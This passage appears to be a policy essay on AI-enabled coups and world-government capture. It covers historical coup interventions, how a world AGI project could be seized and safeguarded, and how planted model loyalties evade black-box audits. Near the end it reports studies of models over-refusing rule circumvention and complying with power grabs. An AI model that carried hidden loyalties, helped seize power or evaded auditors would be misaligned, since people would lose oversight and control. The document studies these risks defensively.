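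Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with one another and had similar AI, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country would therefore need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

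This is only one historical comparison, and Britain's rise took generations. The United States also cannot make advanced chips by itself. If it stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need. Davidson thinks a country with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade. If the break cut every economy to a third of its size, the leader's would still be larger than all the others combined. Because the leader could do without trade, it might also persuade other countries to accept terms that kept them behind.

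### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure about whether other countries could catch up by copying. Discovering a technology is usually much harder than imitating it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the 20th century. He notes that OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 and publishing a graph. When a company sells access to its AI, others can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

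The leader's companies would also want to use their AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company might earn most by using its AI to show German workers how to make robots in a German factory. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales. In a democracy, those companies and many voters would object.

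They would have much less influence after a coup. A small group that had automated the government and much of the economy could order companies to stop selling, even if this made the country poorer for a while. Davidson considers this one of the more likely ways for a single country to outgrow the world. If he is right, an AI-enabled coup in the leading country would give a small group control of the country's lead and make that lead harder for others to close. He also thinks a group of democracies might do the same to authoritarian countries by extending the existing limits on chip sales.

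A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that rivals would find it much harder to copy the leader once AI did all the research. Spies would have nobody to recruit because no human would know the important secrets, and the leader's AI would be better at stopping hackers. The commenter thought even a small country could then outgrow the world if it was years ahead, or perhaps only months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument assumes that the leader can trust its AI not to leak secrets and that rivals cannot learn much from the leader's products.

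Countries might also refuse to join a group that planned to outgrow the rest, for fear that they would later be left behind themselves. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25. A shared ideology could still hold such a group together. A single country would not have this problem, since its government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

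Even a large economic lead might be temporary, because rivals could catch up once the leader had discovered most of what there was to discover. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be almost impossible to overtake.

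### Whether one company could do it

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain a lead by automating its research before anyone else, then use investors' money to buy most of the available chips. Before another company caught up, the leader would have to acquire more machines and factories than everyone else combined.

The world's productive buildings and equipment are worth about $400 trillion. In Davidson's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of equipment that can make copies of itself, and has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then. If it doubled once a year, which is closer to his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would be worth less than $2 trillion.

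He later added that a company might have far better AI than this by the time it began to build, which would make rapid doubling more plausible. But the company's government would also have to let it build an industrial base larger than the country's own. Forethought considers the outcome possible but unlikely.

### Turning better AI into military power

A state that used its lead to make weapons might be able to overpower its rivals without producing half of the world's output. It could use new hacking tools almost immediately, because they need no factory, and rivals might not know about them until their own systems failed. Missile defences or large robot armies would take much longer, because the state would have to test and manufacture them. Rivals could see the factories and would have time to build their own weapons or attack.

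Suppose a state designs a weapon three months before its rival, and each needs a year to build it. The first state will have the weapon to itself for three months. If it can use that time to destroy the rival's data centres and factories, the rival may never catch up. But the lead may give it very little advantage if the rival can still retaliate with nuclear missiles.

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was very large, and few Americans wanted another war. A lead in AI might remove some of these obstacles, because obedient machines could be produced in large numbers and would not tire of fighting. If a group had already used such machines to seize its own country, fewer voters, legislators and officers could stop it from attacking others.

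## Whether organisations above the state have stopped seizures of power

When a president's own legislators and officers can no longer stop him from seizing power, foreign governments still might, alone or through an organisation they belong to. For more than thirty years, such organisations have tried to prevent or reverse coups, almost always in small or poor countries. They have saved some elected governments, usually when a powerful neighbour supplied the force and most of the local army would not fight for the coup's leaders.

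### When the Security Council has acted

The Security Council can act against a coup that it considers a threat to peace, even though the United Nations Charter protects states' domestic affairs. The Council itself decides what counts as a threat. If its members agree, they can order sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member must then refrain from helping the state concerned.

International organisations went furthest to reverse a coup in Haiti, where soldiers overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. The UN Security Council imposed an oil and arms embargo in June 1993 and authorised an invasion in July 1994. The coup's leaders agreed to step down that September, when American paratroopers were already in the air, and Aristide returned in October, three years after the coup. The United States, which supplied nearly all the troops, had its own reason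 to act, since tens of thousands of Haitians were trying to reach Florida by boat.

The Council did much less after Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. It took until December 2022 to pass a resolution, which demanded an end to violence but imposed no sanctions. Even so, China and Russia abstained. Both can veto resolutions and have sold weapons to the generals, whereas Haiti's junta had no ally with a veto.

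The Charter also forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Council's permission. But African organisations have sometimes acted first, and the Council has either approved afterwards or said nothing.

### Whether the African Union reduced coups

In July 2000, African governments adopted the Lomé Declaration, which banned coups. After a coup, the other governments would condemn the new rulers, suspend the country from their continental organisation and give it six months to restore constitutional government before they could impose sanctions. The African Union (AU), which replaced that organisation in 2002, kept these rules. A later charter barred coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to end their rule.

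Successful coups in Africa did become rarer. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état*, counted 88 between 1952 and 2012: 63 before 1990, 15 between then and the Lomé Declaration, and ten after it. That is about 1.7 a year before 1990, 1.4 a year in the 1990s, and 0.8 a year after the declaration.

A count alone cannot show why the rate fell, because coups were also declining around the world, the superpowers had stopped supporting friendly juntas, and more African countries were holding elections. In *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) tried to separate these influences with a statistical model that controlled for factors such as the number of democracies within 1,000 kilometres of each country. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity, larger than the one that followed the end of the Cold War.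 They did not find that the AU deterred fewer plotters in countries where it had little leverage, although they had thought it might.

That last result fits the view that the AU reduced coups only if plotters cared more about recognition, which the AU could refuse to anyone, than about money. If sanctions were preventing coups, they should have worked best in the countries they could harm most. The lack of a difference could also mean that something else was reducing coups across the continent at the same time. The AU's rules applied to nearly every African country at once, so there was no comparable group of countries without them.

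In a 2021 article for ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, Powell, Reynolds and Chacha reported that coup attempts had fallen by nearly 60 per cent compared with the period before the African Union (AU), and by nearly 50 per cent compared with the years between the end of the Cold War and the AU's founding. Successful coups fell by a roughly similar proportion, so plotters who went ahead seem to have succeeded about as often as before. This suggests that any effect came from deterring attempts rather than defeating them. The AU also had some success after coups had taken place. It suspended every country that had a coup between 2004 and 2012, and about half of the juntas lost power.

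The decline did not last. Amani Africa's *Coup d'état continues to surge* counts eleven coups in nine African countries since 2020, nearly two a year and slightly more than Souaré's rate before 1990. Both statistical studies end before this rise. The rules had not changed, but Amani Africa argues that the AU had made coups worthwhile again by accepting their leaders as legitimate rulers.

The African Union (AU) suspended Egypt after General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi took power in 2013, then readmitted it when he won an election the next year, although the AU's charter should have kept him from running. *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, notes that the AU more recently readmitted Guinea after its coup leader won an election, while suspending Guinea-Bissau for a coup in November 2025. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren't sanctions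 preventing coups in Africa?*, the AU has suspended every country that has had a coup since 2003 except Chad. That is true only if the removal of Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe in 2017 was not a coup. The army had detained him, but the AU accepted his departure as a resignation.

These studies count attempts to remove a ruler, so they also leave out rulers who refuse to leave, as Verrin's president did. The Lomé Declaration covers such refusals, and the later charter also covers leaders who rewrite constitutions to stay in office. For 2001 to 2022, allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising* reports 20 coups, six manipulated constitutions and four attempts to stay on after losing an election. Powell and his co-authors say the AU has been less willing to act against sitting leaders. Governments make the AU's decisions, and a president may be reluctant to punish another for ignoring term limits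 if he wants to ignore his own.

### The Gambia, Niger and Benin

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has gone further than the AU. Its members founded it in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990 and has intervened in several countries since (Niyo, 2025).

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) intervened in The Gambia when President Yahya Jammeh refused to leave office after losing the election of December 2016. Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years, conceded at first but changed his mind a week later. ECOWAS sent presidents to persuade him to leave, and threatened force if he stayed beyond the end of his term. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. Senegalese troops crossed the border the same day with support from Nigeria and others.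 Jammeh flew into exile two days later, six weeks after rejecting the result.

Senegal surrounds The Gambia on every side except the coast and has several times its population. The Gambian army was tiny, and its commander said publicly that he would not order his men to fight. Jammeh had no way to resist without the army's support.

ECOWAS failed to reverse a coup in Niger. The presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, and the army's leaders endorsed the coup the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed. Within four days ECOWAS had closed the borders, frozen assets and given the junta a week to restore him. Nigeria cut off the electricity it sold to Niger, which was most of the country's supply. The junta did not restore Bazoum by the deadline, and ECOWAS did not invade. Nigerian senators opposed an invasion, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina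 Faso said they would treat one as a declaration of war on themselves.

In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, citing its sanctions among their reasons. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger the following month, but the three, which had already formed their own alliance, left anyway in January 2025. ECOWAS could no longer threaten to suspend them, and their departure showed other juntas that they could escape its rules by leaving. A usurper could not escape a world government in this way.

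The quickest success was in Benin. On 7 December 2025 soldiers seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. His government asked for help, and Nigeria's president ordered air strikes on the plotters' positions. Within hours, Benin's government said it had defeated the coup, according to Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls this the first military intervention to stop a coup under a protocol that ECOWAS adopted in 1999. The protocol allows members to act when someone overthrows or tries to overthrow an elected government, so they did not have to negotiate rules during the coup.

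ECOWAS also announced a force from Nigeria, Ghana, Ivory Coast and Sierra Leone, but air strikes seem to have mattered more. Jamestown Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* says the strikes disabled the plotters' armoured vehicles and kept them from the main airport and other important sites, without the need for foreign ground troops. Most of Benin's army had stayed loyal, and Nigeria has more than ten times Benin's population. RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025) says France backed the operation.

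ECOWAS protected Talon, an elected president, from his soldiers within a day, but some of his citizens may not have felt rescued. The authorities had ruled that the main opposition party's candidate lacked enough sponsors, leaving the party without a candidate in the presidential election due the following April. ECOWAS did nothing comparable to protect voters' choice of candidates.

The behaviour of the local army explains the results in these three cases at least as well as the speed of ECOWAS's response does. ECOWAS responded to the coup in Niger within days and still failed, because the army had joined the coup and intervening would have meant war. In The Gambia it took six weeks and succeeded, because the army stood aside. Three cases can't prove that the army's behaviour was decisive, especially as Niger is also much larger than The Gambia and had allies.

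### Hungary and Poland

The European Union (EU) has no army, but it pays large sums to its poorer members. It has withheld some of that money from governments that gradually weakened courts and other checks on their power.

Viktor Orbán became Hungary's prime minister in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. Over the next decade his party redrew the electoral map, put allies in charge of courts and watchdogs, and helped friendly businessmen buy up much of the press. Most of this was legal under laws his own party had passed, so there was no single event that outsiders could condemn as a coup.

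The EU's strongest penalty is suspending a member country's right to vote on EU decisions. Under Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty, the other members can do this only after agreeing unanimously that the country is seriously and persistently violating the EU's values. The European Commission, the EU's executive, started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other, so neither was ever in much danger of losing its vote. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that suspending Hungary's vote was never a realistic prospect.

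The EU could withhold money without a unanimous vote. In December 2022, under a new regulation, a large majority of governments suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding, mainly over corruption and public contracts. This was a little under 4 per cent of the country's annual output, and it came 12 years after Orbán took office. In December 2023, after Hungary had passed some judicial reforms, the EU released a separate €10.2 billion. The reforms show that withholding money could win concessions from Orbán, although critics suspected that the EU released the funds partly to get his consent to accession talks with Ukraine.

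Poland made concessions too. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined it €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary body that could punish judges for their rulings. When Poland did not pay, the Commission deducted the fines from its EU funds. Poland abolished the body the following year, but critics also distrusted its replacement.

Voters removed both governments. An opposition coalition won Poland's election in October 2023, and the Commission closed the Article 7 case in May 2024. Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). Magyar had promised to recover the frozen money, so withholding it may have helped him, but nobody can say how many votes it changed. Hungary's economy was weak for other reasons, and its voters were tired of corruption.

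Hungary then reformed quickly, and in October 2026 EU governments ended the 2022 suspension and released the €4.2 billion that it could still recover. In November the Commission found that the new government had met 126 of the 127 conditions for its €10 billion from the EU's recovery fund, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Ultimele două clustere de negocieri pentru aderarea Ucrainei și Republicii Moldova, deschise* (2026). On the same day, Hungary dropped its veto on further accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova. Magyar had denied in May that the two matters were connected. The Article 7 case continued after the suspension ended. Portfolio reports that ministers discussed it in October but did not close it. *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026), by the EPP Group, which includes Magyar's party in the European Parliament, argues that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values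 and that the case should end.

The EU used money to put pressure on governments that still had to win elections. Orbán had tilted elections in his favour, but he conceded when he lost. A ruler who had cancelled elections would have had less to fear from angry voters, especially one with machines to police them.

### What might carry over to AI

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so these cases offer only indirect evidence about one. The biggest difference may be in the army. Jammeh's soldiers could see Senegalese troops coming and decide that he was not worth dying for. An army of machines trained to obey him would not have surrendered for that reason, and a foreign government would have had no commander to contact. An intervening force would have to destroy the machines or find the engineers who could switch them off.

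Outside governments might find it easier to reverse a seizure of power carried out with machines instead of soldiers. ECOWAS governments did not want to kill thousands of Nigerien soldiers, many of whom had been fighting jihadists alongside their own troops, but they might have been more willing to bomb robots. Nigeria's strikes in Benin immobilised vehicles within hours, and a small automated force might be just as vulnerable to a neighbour's aircraft. Air strikes would help against a usurper with a few hundred machines, but not against one whose air defences outmatched his neighbours' aircraft.

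There would also be less time to respond. The plotters in Benin had announced their coup but did not yet control the country, and Talon was free to ask for help. If machines had captured him and every important site in the first hour, there might have been no lawful government left to ask. States could agree in advance who would speak for a country in that situation, perhaps its supreme court or an ambassador abroad, and what its neighbours would be allowed to do. They would also need aircraft and troops ready, as Nigeria had.

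A proposal in Forethought's series on international AI projects shows how much slower diplomacy would be without rules already in place. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause its most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month would be very fast for a treaty, whereas ECOWAS had its rules in place 26 years before it used them in Benin. Forethought also acknowledges that enforcement might not work.

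Control over chips could give outsiders leverage that the EU and ECOWAS lacked. When Nigeria cut off Niger's electricity, ordinary people suffered blackouts but the junta stayed in power. Cutting off computing power could hurt a usurper more directly, because his police and soldiers would need it. This would work best against a country that rented its computing from data centres abroad, since the owner could disconnect it in minutes. A country with its own data centres could keep using the chips it already had, much as Hungary carried on without the €6.3 billion the EU withheld. Robots that could run without a connection would be even harder to stop from outside.

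Small countries might be safer from their own rulers if they rented their AI, because the owner of the data centres could disable an army that was helping a ruler seize power. However, the owner could disable a lawful army just as easily.

A gradual seizure of power that relied on AI might be harder to notice than Hungary's was. EU officials could read Orbán's laws, count his judicial appointments and compare his contracts with market prices. A president who changed the instructions of his army's AI would not have to publish anything. To detect the change, an outside body would have to inspect the AI, and it would need the right to do so before he made the change. But the EU took 12 years to withhold money over abuses that were public, so better inspection would not necessarily lead to a faster response.

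None of these organisations has restrained a great power. The AU made its best-known exception for Egypt, one of the strongest states in Africa. The Security Council's permanent members can veto action against themselves, and all five have nuclear weapons. Yet an AI-enabled coup would be most likely to lead to world domination if it happened in the United States or China. A world government with more force than any state might be able to stop such a coup, but the historical cases provide no evidence either way.

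General Sani Abacha seized power in Nigeria in November 1993. Nigeria was by far the strongest member of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, and no other member tried to remove him. In 1997 his forces began bombarding the junta that had overthrown Sierra Leone's elected president, and the next year they put that president back in office. Abacha ruled Nigeria as a dictator until he died in June 1998.

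## How a world body could be captured, and what would make capture harder

Nigeria supplied most of ECOWAS's military power, so no other member could restrain Abacha. A world body would have the same weakness if it depended on one member for its soldiers, data centres or AI. If several members supplied these, a small group would have to win over or defeat more people to capture the body. But this would help much less if a single cause could corrupt all the members at once.

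### Why independence matters more than numbers

In a footnote to "AGI and World Government", William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar offer a simple model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance, at any one time, of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If that leader alone controlled an AGI project, the chance of an attempt to make it autocratic would also be 20 per cent. If the leaders of four countries all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

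If the same four countries ran separate projects, the chance that at least one had such a leader would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. That is much higher than the figure for a joint project, but the disaster would be smaller, as long as none of the four states could pull ahead of the rest. A would-be autocrat in one state would still face three others with AI of their own, while four leaders who captured a joint project might face no rival.

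The 0.16 per cent figure also depends on the leaders' ambitions being independent, so that one leader wanting to be a dictator doesn't make the others more likely to want the same. But countries go through the same wars and depressions, and their politicians copy each other. Italy, Poland, Germany and Austria all became dictatorships between 1922 and 1934. A joint AI project would add links between its members, such as a shared AI supplier.

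Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a common cause of this kind gives one small group control of all the members, and that otherwise the leaders behave independently. With four members, the risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2 per cent, more than 30 times the original 0.16 per cent.

| Leaders who must all agree | Risk if they are independent | Risk with a 5 per cent common cause |
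|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 24% |
| Two | 4% | 8.8% |
| Four | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| Ten | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Going from four members to ten would hardly reduce the risk of capture. Halving the risk from the common cause, perhaps by adding a second AI supplier, would reduce the total risk to 2.7 per cent with only four members. Once a body has a few members, making them more independent is therefore better than adding new ones.

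The risk of capture also depends on the voting rule. Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a United Nations body for AI led by a council modelled on Switzerland's seven-member government. He wanted no single person to be able to endanger humanity, and wrote that all seven Swiss ministers must sign important decisions, but they can decide by majority. If each of seven members independently had a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that all seven did would be about one in 78,000, but the chance that at least four did would be 3.3 per cent. A council of seven that decided by majority would thus be about 20 times as likely to be captured as a council of four that had to be unanimous.

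A leader who wants autocracy still has to get past judges, engineers and officers, so 20 per cent probably overstates the danger from any one leader. But the model leaves out some routes to capture. A leader with no wish to be a dictator might give in to bribes or threats, and an engineer might take control of the AI without any leader's knowledge. Leaders also change, and if ten successive groups of four ran the project, the chance that all four leaders in at least one group would want autocracy is about 1.6 per cent. AI might let that group stay in power permanently.

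The 20 per cent is a guess, and the design of the project could change it. Forethought expects that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A determined plotter could remove many safeguards, but those safeguards might still deter less determined leaders.

### What 52 per cent of the votes can do

In the coalition that MacAskill proposes, a country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. Forethought lists 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for the other eight founders together, 10 per cent reserved for countries that follow the rules, and 23 per cent for sale. Companies and individuals could buy some of that 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

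The American majority would settle everyday matters, but major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The United States would have to be among those who agreed, because no group could reach two-thirds of the votes without it. If whether each leader wanted autocracy were independent of what the others wanted, as MacAskill and Hadshar assume, the chance that the American leader and at least five others all wanted it would be about 0.2 per cent.

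However, the draft treaty in the same proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' condition, so the protection depends on how the project counts votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to change whom the AI obeys without any ally's support.

Companies would need to buy only 22 points of it. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so non-members that received part of the reserved 10 per cent might not vote either, and companies would then need only 12 points. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most of those are American. An American president could gain control of the project by encouraging them to invest, without breaking any rule.

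If the two-thirds requirement instead applied to all equity, including shares without votes, the nine founders together would barely meet it. With companies holding the 23 per cent and the reserved shares not voting, the founders would have 67 per cent and need 66.7 per cent, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. MacAskill probably intended neither outcome, and he expects many of his details to be wrong. Putting the founders' condition into the treaty would prevent the United States from acting alone, but it would not prevent a single founder from blocking decisions.

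Even with that condition, a small group could do a lot through everyday decisions. The draft's list of major decisions does not include who runs security, who hires the senior staff or who may use the strongest models inside the project. A president could leave the AI's written instructions unchanged and appoint people who would help him get round them. The other members could not vote to punish him, because enforcement is a major decision and their shares together come to 48 per cent.

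Giving every person or every country an equal vote would create other ways to capture a world body. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that after AGI a country might increase its population very quickly, by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. If every person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. Giving each country one vote instead would mean that about 100 small countries each had at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. A rich group might find it easier to buy the governments of small countries than to persuade the voters of large ones. MacAskill and Hadshar would fix each country's voting weight in advance, although they accept that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

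### The rule Intelsat used

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired MacAskill's design, had a better rule for important decisions. Its temporary rules guaranteed the United States a majority, but according to Forethought, 14 kinds of important decision also needed the agreement of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States needed some European support. Because the rule required a fixed share of votes from other members, the United States could not meet it alone, whoever bought the remaining shares.

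Intelsat also had a rule for breaking deadlocks. If members still disagreed after 60 days on certain questions, such as budgets and launches, the United States needed only 8.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. An AGI project could use a similar time limit for its budget, but a time limit would be dangerous for decisions about whom the AI obeys, because a small group could wait for it to expire.

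Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead may accept limits on its voting power. It provides much less evidence that such limits would hold if someone tried to seize the organisation. Nobody could defeat an army by controlling telephone satellites, and armed forces built their own systems. But a member that captured an AGI project could use it to resist punishment.

### Who could seize the weights and data centres

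MacAskill therefore adds physical protections. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Forethought says these measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control after the project has built AGI.

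Splitting the weights would protect a stored copy well, because a thief who broke into one vault would get only a useless fragment. But chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so once the founders had unlocked the weights, a usable copy would exist wherever the AI was running. Some processors keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip, but researchers have broken several protections of this kind when they had physical access to the machine. Soldiers who occupied a data centre might not need to steal the weights, since they could keep the AI running and give it new orders.

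If Verrin hosted half of such a project, Verrin's president could send troops into the data centres to cut the cables connecting them to the other founders. A shut-off switch that works by sending a stop command would then fail. But if the chips need regular permission to keep running, cutting the cables would stop them. The president's engineers would have to alter or replace a great many chips, which would give the other founders time to respond with their half of the computing power.

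A system that needs permission to continue is much harder to seize, but it would also stop if a cable broke accidentally. If each of nine founders could shut everything down, each could also threaten to do so. On MacAskill and Hadshar's assumption, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the nine has a leader with authoritarian ambitions. The project could let any founder order a pause of a few hours and require several to agree to a longer one.

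The equal split of data centres may also leave the founders with unequal computing power. Members could still buy advanced chips for uses outside the project, and American companies already have enormous numbers of them. An American president who obtained the decrypted weights could order those companies to run the model. The other founders would then have half of the project's computing power but perhaps only a small part of the total. They would need large chip reserves of their own to make the split meaningful.

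The United States once had a similar worry about its own weapons abroad. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a single American soldier. From 1962 the United States fitted coded locks to weapons there. A lock could only delay the host country's troops, but that could give the Americans enough time to act. Shut-off switches would also provide only a delay, which would be of little use if the other founders had no force to send.

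### Suppliers, auditors and commanders

A small group that already controlled the AI could attempt a coup without storming a data centre. To prevent this, Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could provide enough disloyal machines for a coup. It adds that the suppliers must not all use AI from the same project to design their products, because that project could corrupt all of those products.

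This advice is hard to reconcile with a single AGI project, which would have no competitors to check its AI. MacAskill still wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down when development becomes dangerous. If the project hired several companies that kept separate staff, training data and models, each could examine the others' work. But the companies would duplicate a lot of effort, and the project's managers would have to resist merging them.

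Auditors need to see much more than a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests of the models' answers mostly missed loyalties they had planted, while checks of the training data found them. Forethought would also give auditors access to the model's internals, its training code and the record of who changed that code. After approving a model, auditors could store a digital fingerprint of its weights in several countries. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so inspectors could tell that the system in use wasn't the one they had approved.

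For robot armies, Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. Many officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general who wanted a large force would have to persuade them, as generals do now. Alternatively, several people could have to approve a large force's orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful ones. The second arrangement would be faster in battle, but fewer people would need to be corrupted. If a president, the speaker of parliament and the chiefs of staff held all the approval codes, they could agree to rule together. Spreading the codes among millions of voters would prevent this, but an army could not fight if it had to wait for their approval.

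Forethought also raises the possibility of forbidding AI weapons to fire on a country's own citizens. The country could still use them abroad, against invaders or against other machines. Under a world government everyone would be a citizen, so the rule would let its AI weapons attack only machines. That might be a good limit, because the government could still destroy a usurper's robot army, but anyone who captured the government would need human soldiers to shoot at crowds.

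People inside a centralized AI project would usually be the first to notice an attempt to capture it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an American government project have a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or stop important steps. An internal audit team would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the risks so that managers did not assess their own work. Staff could trigger an emergency pause or send an objection through a representative who kept their names secret. The project would also prepare a plan for responding to a power grab by insiders.

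In an international project, different member countries could appoint the board, the auditors and the risk team. A group that controlled one government would have to corrupt officials who answered to other governments. But these officials depend on people who understand what the project is doing. If AI did nearly all the research, engineers might not see anything worth reporting. Forethought therefore wants separate human teams to stay in charge of different stages of development even when AI could do all the work.

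### Whether AI would refuse to help

Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and developers could train AI to do the same, but today's models do so unreliably. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on several hundred requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from others. They refused 13.8 per cent when one person would lose power and 41.3 per cent when a whole society would, so they still helped with most of the largest attempts.

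Refusal rates varied widely between models. Across all the requests that would shift power, the most cautious model refused about 35 per cent and the least cautious about 1 per cent. Someone planning a coup could choose the least cautious. But the requests were single messages that proposed no particular method, and they covered offices and fictional worlds as well as governments. Martorell and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a carefully trained military system would respond to an order to surround a parliament.

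A supplier's home country may also influence what its AI refuses. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with state propaganda. All but one of the Chinese-developed models complied less often when a claim was factually grounded but critical of China, with rates 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for similar harmless claims. A world body that bought all its AI from one country might therefore get a system that protected that country's government.

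Buying AI systems from several countries should help, but those systems may still share faults. In PowerBench, American and Chinese models were both slightly more likely to help someone take power from the United States or its allies than from China or its allies. The differences in raw refusal rates were at most 1.7 percentage points, but they show that models from rival countries can share a bias. A world body would have to test its suppliers' systems together and look for cases where they all fail.

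Training AI to follow rules more strictly could create a different problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models from seven families declined 75 per cent of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They often declined even when they recognised what was wrong with the rule. If a small group captured a world government and changed its laws, strictly law-abiding AI would defend the group against anyone who tried to remove it.

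### AI as guardian of a constitution

Some people who work on AI safety would make military AI loyal to democracy itself, as many human soldiers are now, because any group of officials with the power to command an army could conspire to misuse it. AI soldiers with this loyalty would disobey a president who tried to misuse the army, even if the courts and generals had joined him. Unlike human soldiers, they would not need to know whether the rest of the army would also refuse.

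This would let AI make the final decision on whether a government was legitimate. Critics call placing well-aligned AI in control "handoverism". According to *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people should keep control and use AI to monitor other AI. The article doubts that the companies have a workable plan for this, and concludes that not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative to putting AI in control that wouldn't be worse.

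A misaligned AI guardian would be most dangerous in a world government, because no outside army could defeat it. A guardian that could only refuse orders would be safer than one that could also give them. For example, it could block a president's order to arrest his opponents, but it could not have the president arrested. It could still do harm by mistake, such as by misreading the law and refusing to defend a country.

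Much would depend on who interpreted the guardian's instructions. Developers could train it to do what the constitution's drafters meant, but the drafters might have hidden some of their intentions from everyone else. Developers could train it to obey a court, but then the court could stage a coup. If a human supreme court suddenly claimed the powers of the president and parliament, the army would probably ignore it, but AI trained to obey the court would comply. If the guardian interpreted the text for itself, somebody might find an unanticipated loophole. Forethought does not settle on any of these options. Its firmest advice is to test the instructions and the AI against a huge number of strange cases before relying on them.

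AI companies now write the constitutions for their own models. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans select them instead. After three months of training, the council would choose three from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Members would serve two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

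Choosing council members at random makes it hard to bribe them in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. But a government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably help prepare their training materials, and it would also assess the drafts and could suggest amendments. A president who controlled the agency could influence the council without approaching any of its members. The council would choose only the text, so auditors would still have to check that a company had trained its AI to follow it.

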